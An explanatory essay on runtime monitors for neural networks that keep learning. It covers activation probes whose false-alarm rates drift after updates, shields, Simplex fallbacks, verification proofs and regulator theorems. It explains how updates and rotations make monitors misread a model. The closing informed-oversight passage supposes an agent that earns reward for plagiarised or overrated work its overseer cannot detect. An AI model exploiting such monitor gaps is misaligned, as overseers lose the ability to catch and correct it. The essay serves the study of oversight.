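# Runtime monitors for neural networks that keep learning: what they can check and how capable they must be

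## What a monitor watches, and how a network keeps learning

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. Engineers use such monitors in aviation and in partly automated cars, where far more situations can arise than anyone can test beforehand. The problem is worse for neural networks, because their inputs are photographs, sensor readings or free text, and no test set comes close to covering them. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes checking a network on the inputs it actually receives, as it receives them.

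Most large AI models stop learning before their public release. Some networks keep learning in use, which researchers call continual learning. A monitor built for such a network soon watches a slightly different one. Whether the monitor still works depends on what it reads and on what changed in the network.

### Weights, activations and one learning step

A neural network is made of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. (Most neurons then apply another rule, such as turning negative sums into zero, which does not change the positive numbers used below.) The sums are the network's activations. The network computes new activations for each input, but its weights stay the same until learning changes them.

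Suppose a network has one input, two middle neurons and one output neuron. The middle neurons have the weights 0.5 and 1.0. The output neuron multiplies their results by its own weights, 1.0 and 0.5, and adds them. For an input of 2, the middle neurons compute the activations 1.0 and 2.0, and the output is 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 2.0 = 2.0.

Suppose the right answer turns out to be 3. A learning step shifts every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the error. Under the usual rule, gradient descent, each shift equals the error times a small learning rate times the effect of that weight on the output. Here the error is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The output neuron's weights rise by 0.1 and 0.2, to 1.1 and 0.7. The middle neurons' weights rise by 0.2 and 0.1, to 0.7 and 1.1. The same input of 2 now produces activations of 1.4 and 2.2 and an output of 3.08.

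The step also changed the network's output for inputs that were not part of the experience. An input of 1 used to give 1.0 and now gives 1.54. In large networks, this spillover can destroy earlier knowledge, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, describes the effect as being as inevitable in modern language models as in the toy networks of 35 years ago. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tests for it directly by writing twenty facts into the same language model one after another and measuring how well the model can still use the earlier ones.

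### How the weights change in use

Systems that take a learning step after each experience are closest to the example above. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, had a language model make 16 parallel attempts at a task, such as fixing a fault in a software project. They scored the attempts and adjusted trainable weights before the next round, and the adjustments carried over from task to task. A NASA F-15 flew with a network that learned during flight. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods, including a borderline case in which the system adjusts its weights to a single input and resets them before the next one, so nothing accumulates.

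Other developers retrain periodically on usage data. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, does this with its programming model Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Users work with the current version, and the company turns their reactions into reward signals, computes an adjustment to all the weights, tests the updated model and releases it. One cycle takes about five hours, whereas most other providers, by Cursor's account, release a new model only every few months. The weights don't change between releases, which gives the builders of a monitor time to re-check it, though much less time in a five-hour cycle than in one that lasts months.

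Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network on a chosen set of examples, for instance to suit one customer. Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive, so developers often train an adapter instead, a small set of extra weights beside the old ones. The standard design comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. If a layer of the network has the weight matrix W₀ and receives the input x, the adapted layer computes

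W₀x + BAx,

where training changes only the two thin matrices B and A. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W₀ holds a million numbers, while B and A with an inner width of 4 hold 8,000 between them. An operator can keep the adapter separate and swap it for another, or add BA into W₀ once and for all. The layer's results change either way. That the old weights stay fixed does not mean that the activations do.

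Compression changes a network's weights without any learning, but a monitor still has a changed network to watch. The most common form, quantization, stores each number with fewer digits to save memory and computing time. Rounding the small network's weights to the nearest quarter after its learning step gives 0.75 and 1.0 in the middle and 1.0 and 0.75 at the output, which changes its answer to an input of 2 from 3.08 to 3.0. The word "update" covers all these changes, from a single learning step to a new release.

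### Learning in the context window

A language model can also use experience without any update to its weights. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, including instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier attempts. If a user mentions a name at the start of a chat, the model can use it later because the name is still in the window. Similarly, changing the small network's input from 2 to 3 moves the original activations from 1.0 and 2.0 to 1.5 and 3.0 but leaves the weights unchanged. The "memory" of commercial chatbots also works without changing weights. Transformer explains that the product keeps notes in a separate database and looks them up when needed.

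Mirtaheri and colleagues ran a model of 9 billion weights through 109 tasks in four environments. On average, it solved 28.8% of them without any carried-over experience, 49.4% when earlier attempts were replayed in its context window, and 51.6% when weight updates were added as well. Most of the gain came from the context, but each environment had only 21 to 44 tasks. A window has limited room for old and new experiences, and every extra page takes more computation. Storing what the model learns in its weights avoids both problems, but changing the weights takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt another. The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimistic argument that long enough windows might make weight updates unnecessary, because a model that could fit someone's first six months in a job into its window would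 not need to move them into its weights. This argument rests on a forecast of how large windows will become.

The distinction matters for a monitor. While the weights stay fixed, a given input produces the same activations as it did when the engineers built the monitor. The monitor can still go wrong if the context fills with material unlike any of its examples. After a weight update, even a familiar input can produce unfamiliar activations.

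### What a monitor reads and does

Monitors differ in what they read. Some check the inputs and raise an alarm when, for example, a camera image looks unlike the training images. Some check the outputs, like the text filters that screen a chatbot's replies. Others read activations. Early monitors for image classifiers recorded which neurons were active together during training and flagged unfamiliar patterns. A monitor can also read the weights and compare them before and after an update.

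Monitors also differ in the data, if any, that their builders fitted them on. A hand-written rule, such as a minimum altitude, needs no fitting. But engineers can't write a formula for "harmful request". Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues point out that in such cases they have to measure a surrogate, a quantity that tends to accompany the failure. Engineers usually choose or train the surrogate on examples, which limit what it can detect.

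The monitor checks whether this measurement falls within an accepted range. If it doesn't, the monitor raises an alarm and may alert a person, block the output or hand control to a simpler fallback system. For systems that learn in use, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues recommend keeping logs and recalibrating the monitor at set intervals as part of maintenance.

### Probes, thresholds and error rates

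Much of the research on updates concerns the probe, a kind of monitor that needs little compute. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that engineers train on a network's activations to detect one condition. A linear probe multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds the results to get a score. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran up to 1,000 labelled prompts for each condition through a language model, recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, and fitted a probe on part of that record. Duan then left the probe unchanged.

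Suppose a probe on the small network multiplies the two middle activations by 0.4 and 0.1 and adds the results. An input of 2 then scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.60. Suppose also that each input summarises a request in one number and that people have labelled nine requests. The probe raises an alarm when the score is at or above a threshold of 0.65. The last column shows the same probe's results on the network after the learning step described above.

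| Request | Input | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Harmless | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Harmless | 1.4 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Harmless | 2.0 | 0.60 | **0.78** |
| Harmless | 2.6 | **0.78** | **1.01** |
| Harmful | 1.8 | 0.54 | **0.70** |
| Harmful | 2.4 | **0.72** | **0.94** |
| Harmful | 3.0 | **0.90** | **1.17** |
| Harmful | 4.0 | **1.20** | **1.56** |

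*Bold scores raise an alarm.*

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm. Before the learning step, it is one in five, or 20%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, here three in four, or 75%. Both rates depend on the threshold, and a stricter one would flag fewer harmful requests and fewer harmless ones.

Researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve) because it does not depend on that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless case, and the harmful case scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. A perfect probe would have an AUC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5.

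The learning step multiplies every score by 1.3. The order of the nine requests doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.85. But a second harmless request now crosses the threshold, which doubles the false-positive rate to 40%. The true-positive rate also rises, to 100%, so an operator who counts only missed attacks would think the monitor had improved.

Real models show the same gap between the two measures. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then swapped in updated versions of public language models. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons. On a million harmless requests, that would raise the number of false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000, and anyone who checked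 only the AUC after the update would miss the increase.

### Why a monitor of activations depends on the weights

An update can change a probe's verdict even when it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Suppose we take the small network as it was before its learning step and swap its two middle neurons, along with all their weights. The middle weights are now 1.0 and 0.5, and the output weights are 0.5 and 1.0. Every input still gives exactly the same output, so a monitor of outputs would give the same verdicts as before. But for an input of 2, the activations are now 2.0 and 1.0 instead of 1.0 and 2.0, and the probe's score is 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.90, so a harmless request that used to pass now raises an alarm.

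Engineers do something very similar to large models on purpose. Language models have a few activations far larger than the rest, which makes the activations hard to store with few digits. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) spreads these large values out before compression by multiplying the activations by an orthogonal matrix Q (in effect, a rotation of the coordinates). It builds the reverse rotation into the next set of weights, so the two cancel and the model's output stays the same up to rounding. *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) describes such rotations as an important preparatory step in compression.

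If a model's activations are a row of numbers h and the probe's weights are a row p, the score is hpᵀ. After the rotation Q, the unchanged probe computes hQpᵀ, which is generally a different number. The rotation loses no information, so an operator who knows Q can recover every score exactly by rotating the probe as well. Since QQᵀ is the identity matrix, (hQ)(pQ)ᵀ = hpᵀ. Ordinary learning doesn't provide such a matrix, so someone has to estimate how the coordinates moved. There may be no single rotation that describes the change, or the network may no longer represent the distinction the probe measured.

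Watching only the outputs is simpler, and for some purposes it is the right choice. Duan notes that text filters are easier to reuse across models but cannot detect what happens inside a model before it answers. A probe can detect this activity, but it is specific to one set of weights.

Monitoring a network that keeps learning therefore raises three questions. The first is what a monitor can check, given that it has to decide while the network is running and has seen only part of what the network will do. The second is how much the builders must understand about the inside of a network that keeps changing. The third is how capable the monitor must be. A small fixed program might be able to keep up with a capable learner, or the monitor might have to become an agent too, a system that chooses actions over many steps in pursuit of a goal.

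## Which properties theory says a monitor can check

A run is the sequence of steps a system takes, and it may have no fixed end. A monitor must reach its verdict from the part of the run it has already seen. A requirement divides runs into permitted and forbidden ones, and whether a monitor can check it depends on how much the beginning of a run reveals about the rest.

### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Under the definition in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), every run that violates a safety property has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank must never hold less than a litre. Once the level has dropped to half a litre, nothing later makes the run acceptable. A safety property can also depend on earlier events, as in the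 rule that an opened valve must stay open for at least three seconds.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that a rover reaches its target. However long the rover has wandered, it could still arrive, so no finite part of a run can prove a failure. Adding a deadline of 500 steps turns the requirement into a safety property, because a rover that hasn't arrived by step 500 has failed.

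Fred Schneider proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor limited to watching a run and stopping it can enforce only safety properties. To enforce a requirement, the monitor must stop every forbidden run at some point, and it can base that decision only on the steps so far. It therefore also stops every other run that begins with the same steps. If the monitor never stops a permitted run, all runs with that beginning must be forbidden. So every forbidden run has a beginning after which no continuation is permitted, which is the definition of a safety property.

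The converse does not hold, because stopping a program does not stop events outside it. If the tank is draining while the valve is shut, halting the controller lets the level fall below a litre. A monitor that watches one run at a time also can't enforce requirements that compare runs. For example, if a bank's software must give the same answer to two customers who differ only in name, no single run violates the rule.

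Raising an alarm about a property is less demanding than enforcing it. In runtime verification, a property is monitorable if, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would settle whether the run satisfies it. Every safety property is monitorable, and so are some liveness properties.

| Requirement | Kind | What a monitor can report |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never holds less than a litre | Safety | A violation, once it has happened |
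| The rover reaches its target within 500 steps | Safety | Success or failure |
| The rover eventually reaches its target | Liveness, monitorable | Success, but never failure |
| The rover returns to its charger again and again, without end | Liveness, not monitorable | Nothing final |

### Early warning needs a prediction

An alarm raised after the tank has run dry is certain to be correct, but it comes too late to prevent the failure. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet. Whether it can still stop depends on its speed, its brakes and the road ahead, and a record of the drive so far doesn't contain all of that. To warn early, a monitor therefore needs a model of what the system and its surroundings can do next.

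Such a model can cover every possible future or only the likely ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the likely ones. A trained model predicts the system's next states, and the monitor calculates the margin by which they stay within the limits. In one example, a cart balances a pole. For 20 steps, the pole must stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The margin is the smallest distance to either limit during those steps.

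This differs from an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, which produced movements unlike those in training, but the controller still kept the pole up in many of these settings. A monitor that flags anything unfamiliar would have raised false alarms in those cases.

Forecasts can be wrong, so the monitor puts a range around each one. It widens the range when the true value falls outside and narrows it slightly when the true value falls inside. If δ is the intended share of misses, δ₁ its starting setting and γ the rate of adjustment, then after T steps the actual share differs from δ by at most

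(max{δ₁, 1 − δ₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

With δ and δ₁ at 10% and γ at 0.01, the bound is 91/T, or 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.91 after 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, so it also holds if the controller's weights change. But it limits only the average, so all the misses could fall in the seconds before a crash. Lin and colleagues also assume that the monitor has error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the state of the system.

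### What a computer can decide

A monitor can easily check the run so far whenever a program can decide the property on finite runs. For the three-second valve rule, the monitor needs to remember the valve's position and count to three. The work per second doesn't depend on how capable the controller is or whether it is still learning.

Proving that a network will respect a limit for every possible input is harder. Most verification research deals with ReLU neurons, which turn negative sums into zero. For any given pattern of zeroed neurons, the rest of the network is a linear formula, and a standard calculation shows whether any input with that pattern breaks the limit. The number of patterns is finite, so the problem is decidable, but 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether a violating input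 exists is NP-complete. A violating input can be checked quickly once someone has it, but no known method finds one or rules it out quickly in every case.

Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating with ranges. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives a small example. Inputs run from −5 to 3, and the output must stay between −2 and 12. A rough calculation for all inputs at once gives outputs from 0 to 13. That exceeds the limit of 12, but the true range may be smaller, so the calculation doesn't settle the question. Splitting the inputs at −1 gives outputs from 2 to 10 for one half and from 0 to 5 for the other. Both ranges are within the limits, which proves the requirement holds for all inputs from −5 to 3. Large networks may need a huge number of splits.

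Rice's theorem limits what a monitor can predict about a learner with no bound on its memory or running time. For any question about what a program computes, no single method can give the right answer for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. Suppose a learner runs a calculation and opens a valve if and only if the calculation ends. A method that could always predict whether the valve will open could also determine whether any calculation ends, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

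The theorem rules out a perfect method for all learners over unlimited time, but it still allows a proof about one particular learner, a simulation of the next hundred steps, or a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know". A real computer has finite memory, so the question is decidable in principle, but the machine has too many possible states to search them all.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues more broadly that nobody can reliably predict some capabilities of advanced AI before they appear. By "monitorability" he means the ability to make such predictions, not the ability to reach a verdict on a run. He cites a related theorem by van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, which shows that an observer can't always tell from a robot's program whether the robot will always obey a set of rules. Part of his case rests instead on slow human reactions and on behaviour that emerges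 when components interact. These may be good reasons for caution, but they don't follow from that theorem. A monitor that checks each action as the system proposes it doesn't need to predict capabilities.

### How learning uses up a proof

A proof about a network holds for the weights that the engineers analysed. Take a single-layer network that multiplies each input in a list x by the corresponding weight in a list w and adds the results, so its output is w·x. The norm of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the norm of x is at most 1, the largest possible output equals the norm of w. Suppose engineers prove before release that this maximum is 0.8, below the limit of 1.0.

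The network then learns in use, and each learning step changes w by at most 0.01 in norm. One step can raise the maximum by at most 0.01, so after k steps the maximum is at most 0.8 + 0.01k. That is within the limit for k up to 20, but after 21 steps the maximum could be 1.01. At one learning step per second, the proof holds for 20 seconds.

The network may still be safe after that. The maximum reaches 1.0 at step 20 only if every step pushes the weights in the direction they already point. If the steps were all at right angles to w and to one another, the maximum after 20 steps would be about 0.801. The engineers could find the actual maximum by recalculating the norm of w, which would take almost no time for this network, but no such shortcut exists for a network with many layers.

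Wei and Liu extend the same idea to deeper networks. They replace every weight with an interval and prove the requirement for all weights inside it, so the proof holds until a weight leaves its interval. They tested this on a network that predicts human movement and takes a learning step with each prediction. Verifying it from scratch took 11.55 seconds on average. Reusing the old splits of the inputs cut this to 3.90 seconds, and also using intervals five times as wide as the largest single change cut it to 0.43 seconds. The proofs covered only about 93% of sampled inputs with the fast method and 94% with the slow one, and verification was inconclusive for the rest.

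### Reusing a proof after an update

An update changes many weights, but most of the old proof may still hold. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store a proof as a sequence of ranges, one for each layer. After an update, they check whether each new layer still maps the range before it into the range after it. If every layer passes, the whole proof still holds. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run in parallel.

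For example, suppose the small network from the first section takes inputs from 0 to 2 and its output must not exceed 3.5. Before the learning step, the engineers prove that the middle activations never exceed 1.5 and 2.5 respectively, which leaves some room above their actual maxima of 1.0 and 2.0. With output weights of 1.0 and 0.5, activations in these ranges give an output of at most 1.5 + 1.25 = 2.75.

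After the learning step, the middle weights are 0.7 and 1.1, so the activations reach 1.4 and 2.2, which are still within the old ranges. The new output weights are 1.1 and 0.7, so the largest output those ranges allow is 1.1 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 3.4. This is within the limit, so the proof still holds.

Suppose instead that the first middle weight had risen to 0.8. The corresponding activation could then reach 1.6, outside the old range. If the engineers widen the range to 1.6, the bound on the output becomes 3.51 and the proof fails. The true maximum is only 3.30, because the two activations never reach the tops of their ranges together. The network is safe, but the engineers need a more precise calculation to show it.

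Cheng and Yan tried their method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Checking four successively fine-tuned networks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time, assuming all the separate checks run in parallel. They verified only the layers after the image-processing part, whose weights they kept fixed, because existing tools could not handle the full network. In the worst case, the first range fails and nothing is reusable.

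Later tools reuse other parts of a proof. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, keep the list of cases into which the verifier split the original problem, drop the splits that helped little, and start from the rest. This made verification of updated networks 2.4 times as fast on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the size of the network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) lists several more such tools and warns, by comparison with other incremental algorithms, that a general update may require repeating much of the work.

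Developers can also restrict the learning so that the proof stays valid. In the w·x example, they could shrink w whenever its norm rises above 1.0. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this for larger networks. Its method calculates a lower and an upper limit for every weight such that any network within the limits meets the requirement. If an update pushes a weight past a limit, the method moves the weight back to that limit. The guarantee does not depend on the training data or the learning method.

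Their requirement is a minimum average accuracy on an earlier task, so it allows individual mistakes. They estimate the average from a sample and need a safety margin for the estimation error. With 10,000 test examples and 99% confidence, their formula gives about 1.5 percentage points. The calculated ranges become looser in deep and wide networks, and the limits on the early layers can become so tight that those layers effectively stop learning. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the approach to networks that choose actions and certifies weights for a given set of critical situations. If the original network is unsafe in those situations, there are no certified weights to start from.

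### Shields

All these methods have to account for changes in the weights. A shield doesn't, because it checks only the learner's actions. It lets safe actions through to the environment and replaces unsafe ones. Schneider's theorem concerns monitors that can only stop a run, so it doesn't apply to a monitor that can substitute another action.

Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield for a water tank that holds 100 litres. A learning controller opens and closes the inflow valve and is trained to save energy. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The builders know that an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second and that 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The controller has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, because the builders don't know this.

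The builders compute the shield in advance:

1. They list every combination of water level, valve position and time since the last switch. Together with the rules, this gives 602 states.
2. They mark the states that break a rule.
3. They also mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state, assuming the worst inflow and outflow that the model allows.
4. They repeat the third step until no new states qualify. From every unmarked state, at least one action is then certain to lead to another unmarked state.

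In operation, the shield looks up the current state and allows only actions that are certain to lead to an unmarked state. Suppose the tank holds 94 litres and the controller tries to open the valve. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds and could let in 6 litres. With no outflow, this would fill the tank to its 100-litre capacity, so the shield keeps the valve shut. At 93 litres, the shield lets the valve open because the level would reach 99 litres at most. If the valve closed at 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

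Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never runs out of safe actions and that it blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. Neither proof depends on the controller's weights, so the guarantee holds whatever the controller learns, and even if an update replaces it entirely. Computing this shield took less than a second. In another experiment, a simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall when it had a shield, but was still hitting walls at the end of training without one.

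The shield has to stay in place after learning ends. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the controller may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield has always corrected them. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) measured this with a controller that balances a pendulum. The controller proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs when its training data contained only the corrected actions, but in none when the unsafe proposals stayed in the data with a penalty.

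### The Neural Simplex Architecture

The Neural Simplex Architecture hands control to a simpler program when a neural network's proposed action is dangerous. It builds on the older Simplex architecture, which engineers developed to test new controllers and update them safely during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). In Simplex, a fast but untrusted controller normally runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when needed. In the neural version, Phan and colleagues use a neural network as the untrusted controller and retrain it while the simple one is in charge.

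The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. Phan and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated rover that travels at up to 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. Its braking distance from a speed v is v²/(2 × 1.6), which is 0.2 metres at full speed. They add a safety distance of 0.2 metres and 0.01 metres for obstacles that stick out between two sensors, so at full speed the nearest obstacle must be at least 0.41 metres away.

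Every tenth of a second, the monitor simulates the network's proposed action one step ahead. If the rover is moving at full speed towards an obstacle 0.45 metres away and the proposed action is to continue, the distance one step later would be 0.37 metres. That is too little, so the simple controller takes over and brakes. The network gets control back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, which prevents constant switching.

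The monitor intervened in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without its monitor from 1,000 starting points, before and after this retraining. After retraining, it reached the target in 970 runs instead of 865. It proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs instead of 100, so it needed the monitor less often but still needed it.

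A rover can brake as a fallback, but other systems have no equivalent. Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its simple controller can only turn the pump off, since insulin can't be removed once it has been delivered. The monitor therefore has to predict how the patient's blood sugar will respond to insulin already in the body. An aircraft can't stop in flight either, and NASA limited its F-15 learner's authority over the controls.

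### What the guarantee costs

A shield or a Simplex monitor needs a trusted model of the environment. Suppose a pressure surge lets 3 litres per second into the water tank instead of 2. The shield still allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank could have taken in 9 litres and overflowed. The proof by Alshiekh and colleagues explicitly excludes such cases. The monitor can detect that the level is rising faster than the model permits, but perhaps not in time to prevent the overflow. Phan and colleagues also leave errors in their model of the controlled system to future work.

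The monitor also needs access to the current state. In an experiment with a submarine video game, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield received the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator. A physical system needs sensors to measure such quantities. Every action also has to pass through the monitor, because the proof doesn't cover actions that bypass it.

Finally, someone has to state the danger as a precise rule. This is possible for a water level, a distance or a list of files that a program must not delete, but not for harmful requests to a chatbot, so a shield would have nothing to enforce there even with a perfect model of the environment.

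## How much of the network theory says a monitor must understand

When nobody can state the danger as a rule for a shield to enforce, a monitor needs other evidence, such as the network's activations. How much of them it must understand is a version of a question from the 1950s, when researchers in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, began to work out what a regulator needs to know about the system it regulates.

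### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found the field, started by counting. Suppose a system can suffer D different disturbances and the regulator has R different responses. Suppose also that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Some response then has to serve for at least D/R disturbances, and these all end differently. So the regulator can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R, or in logarithms,

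log(outcomes) ≥ log D − log R.

The law of requisite variety implies that with eight disturbances and two responses, at least four outcomes remain (in bits, 3 − 1 = 2). *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (Ashby, 1958) connects the law with Claude Shannon's theorem on how much noise a correction channel can remove from a message.

A monitor that only raises an alarm has two responses, which would give it very little control if different disturbances led to different outcomes under the same response, as the law assumes. Engineers choose a fallback that makes this assumption false. For example, when the rover from the previous section brakes, it stops, whichever obstacle was ahead. *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium, which can only increase or decrease its random movements but copes with a complex environment of food and poisons.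 The artificial pancreas, by contrast, has no single response that works for every disturbance.

The law limits what a regulator can achieve with a given number of responses, but it does not establish what the regulator must know to choose between them.

### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, set out to prove that regulation requires a model. In their setting, the system is in a state s, and each state has a fixed probability. The regulator picks an action r, possibly at random, and a fixed rule ψ turns the pair into an outcome z = ψ(s, r). An optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that it minimises the entropy

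H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the state, r = h(s).

The proof first shows that in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator uses must lead to the same outcome. If some led to outcome z₁ and others to z₂, the regulator could lower the entropy by shifting a little probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, so it would not be optimal. For example, changing the overall probabilities of the two outcomes from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.3 lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.88. Since all the actions used in a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome, which leaves a function from states to actions.

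"Model" here means only this function. A monitor that raises an alarm exactly when the network is in a harmful state is therefore a model of the network, even if it sorts a trillion possible states into only two groups. Conant and Ashby accept that some optimal regulators are not models, because they choose at random between equally good actions. They call these regulators unnecessarily complex.

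Conant and Ashby's measure of success, the entropy of the outcomes, also can't distinguish a monitor that is always right from one that is always wrong. If the outcomes are "right verdict" and "wrong verdict", the entropy is zero in both cases. Conant and Ashby set such cases aside by assuming that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

People disagree about whether the paper proves what its title claims, as Harwood (2024) points out in *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. Researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model inside. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) defend a different form of the intuition by showing that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having a model. That may be a fact about the observer's description,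 so it doesn't assure engineers that they would find a model inside the machine.

Conant and Ashby note that if the probabilities of the states shift slowly, the best regulator is still a function of the state, but that function may have to change. For an alarm, the function stays the same, because the monitor should always respond to harmful states and only to those. Learning instead changes how the network's activations reveal the state. The theorem doesn't cover inferring the state from activations, because it assumes the regulator already has the state. In the earlier example, swapping two neurons left the network's behaviour unchanged, but the probe misread it.

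### When a regulator has to hold a model

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, criticises the theorem for counting a regulator as a model even if it only copies its input to its output, however complicated the system is. Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly.

He repairs the second fault by letting the regulator see only some evidence x, such as a set of activations. The regulator then does best by acting on the posterior P(s | x), the probability of each state given the evidence. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, it gains nothing by treating them differently. This still shows only that the regulator behaves as if it calculated a posterior, not that it does so internally. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) also lets chance affect the outcome, such as when a human operator sometimes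 overlooks an alarm.

To get a regulator that really must hold a model, Wentworth adds a second round of information. The regulator sees x, stores a summary m, and later sees y, which determines the decision it has to make. It then acts on m and y alone. He assumes that:

- the regulator's decisions are optimal;
- it needs information from the first round in the second;
- storage is costly, so m contains as little as possible;
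- y can pose many different decisions, so that for any two different posteriors, at least one y calls for different actions.

Under these conditions, m must contain exactly the posterior. It has to distinguish between pieces of evidence that lead to different posteriors, because some later decision will depend on the difference. Recording anything more would waste storage, since no decision will depend on which of two pieces of evidence the regulator saw if both lead to the same posterior.

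An alarm doesn't meet the last condition. Suppose that missing a harmful request is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and let p be the probability that a request is harmful. The expected loss is 9p for silence and 1 − p for an alarm, so the monitor should raise an alarm when p is above 0.1. Because the decision is the same every time, the monitor only has to keep one bit, which records whether p is above 0.1. If the operator can change the losses after the monitor has read the activations, the monitor has to keep p itself. If the operator can ask anything, such as which file the network is about to delete and why, the monitor has to keep the probability of every state that could affect an answer.

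*Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem* (2025) applies the idea to tests of AI systems, which also end in a pass or a fail. It treats the evaluator as a regulator and notes that tests of complex work, such as fixing faults in real software, already involve partial models of a computer system. That describes those tests fairly, but it doesn't follow from Wentworth's theorem. The theorem concerns what a regulator must store between one round and the next, not how much knowledge and computation it needs to reach a verdict, which can be any amount even when the verdict is a single bit.

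### Informed oversight

A weak computer can have an advantage over a far more powerful one if it made the number that the other has to factor. The weak computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but the powerful one has no known practical way to recover them from the product alone.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a version in which a strong agent B oversees a weak agent A. A's reward is B's estimate of the true value of A's output. If that estimate takes account of everything A knows, A does best by producing what B really wants. But if A knows something that B doesn't, A may get a higher reward for an output that B overrates, even when B is smarter. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent that plagiarized a passage knows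 that it did, but its overseer might have to search every book ever written to find out.

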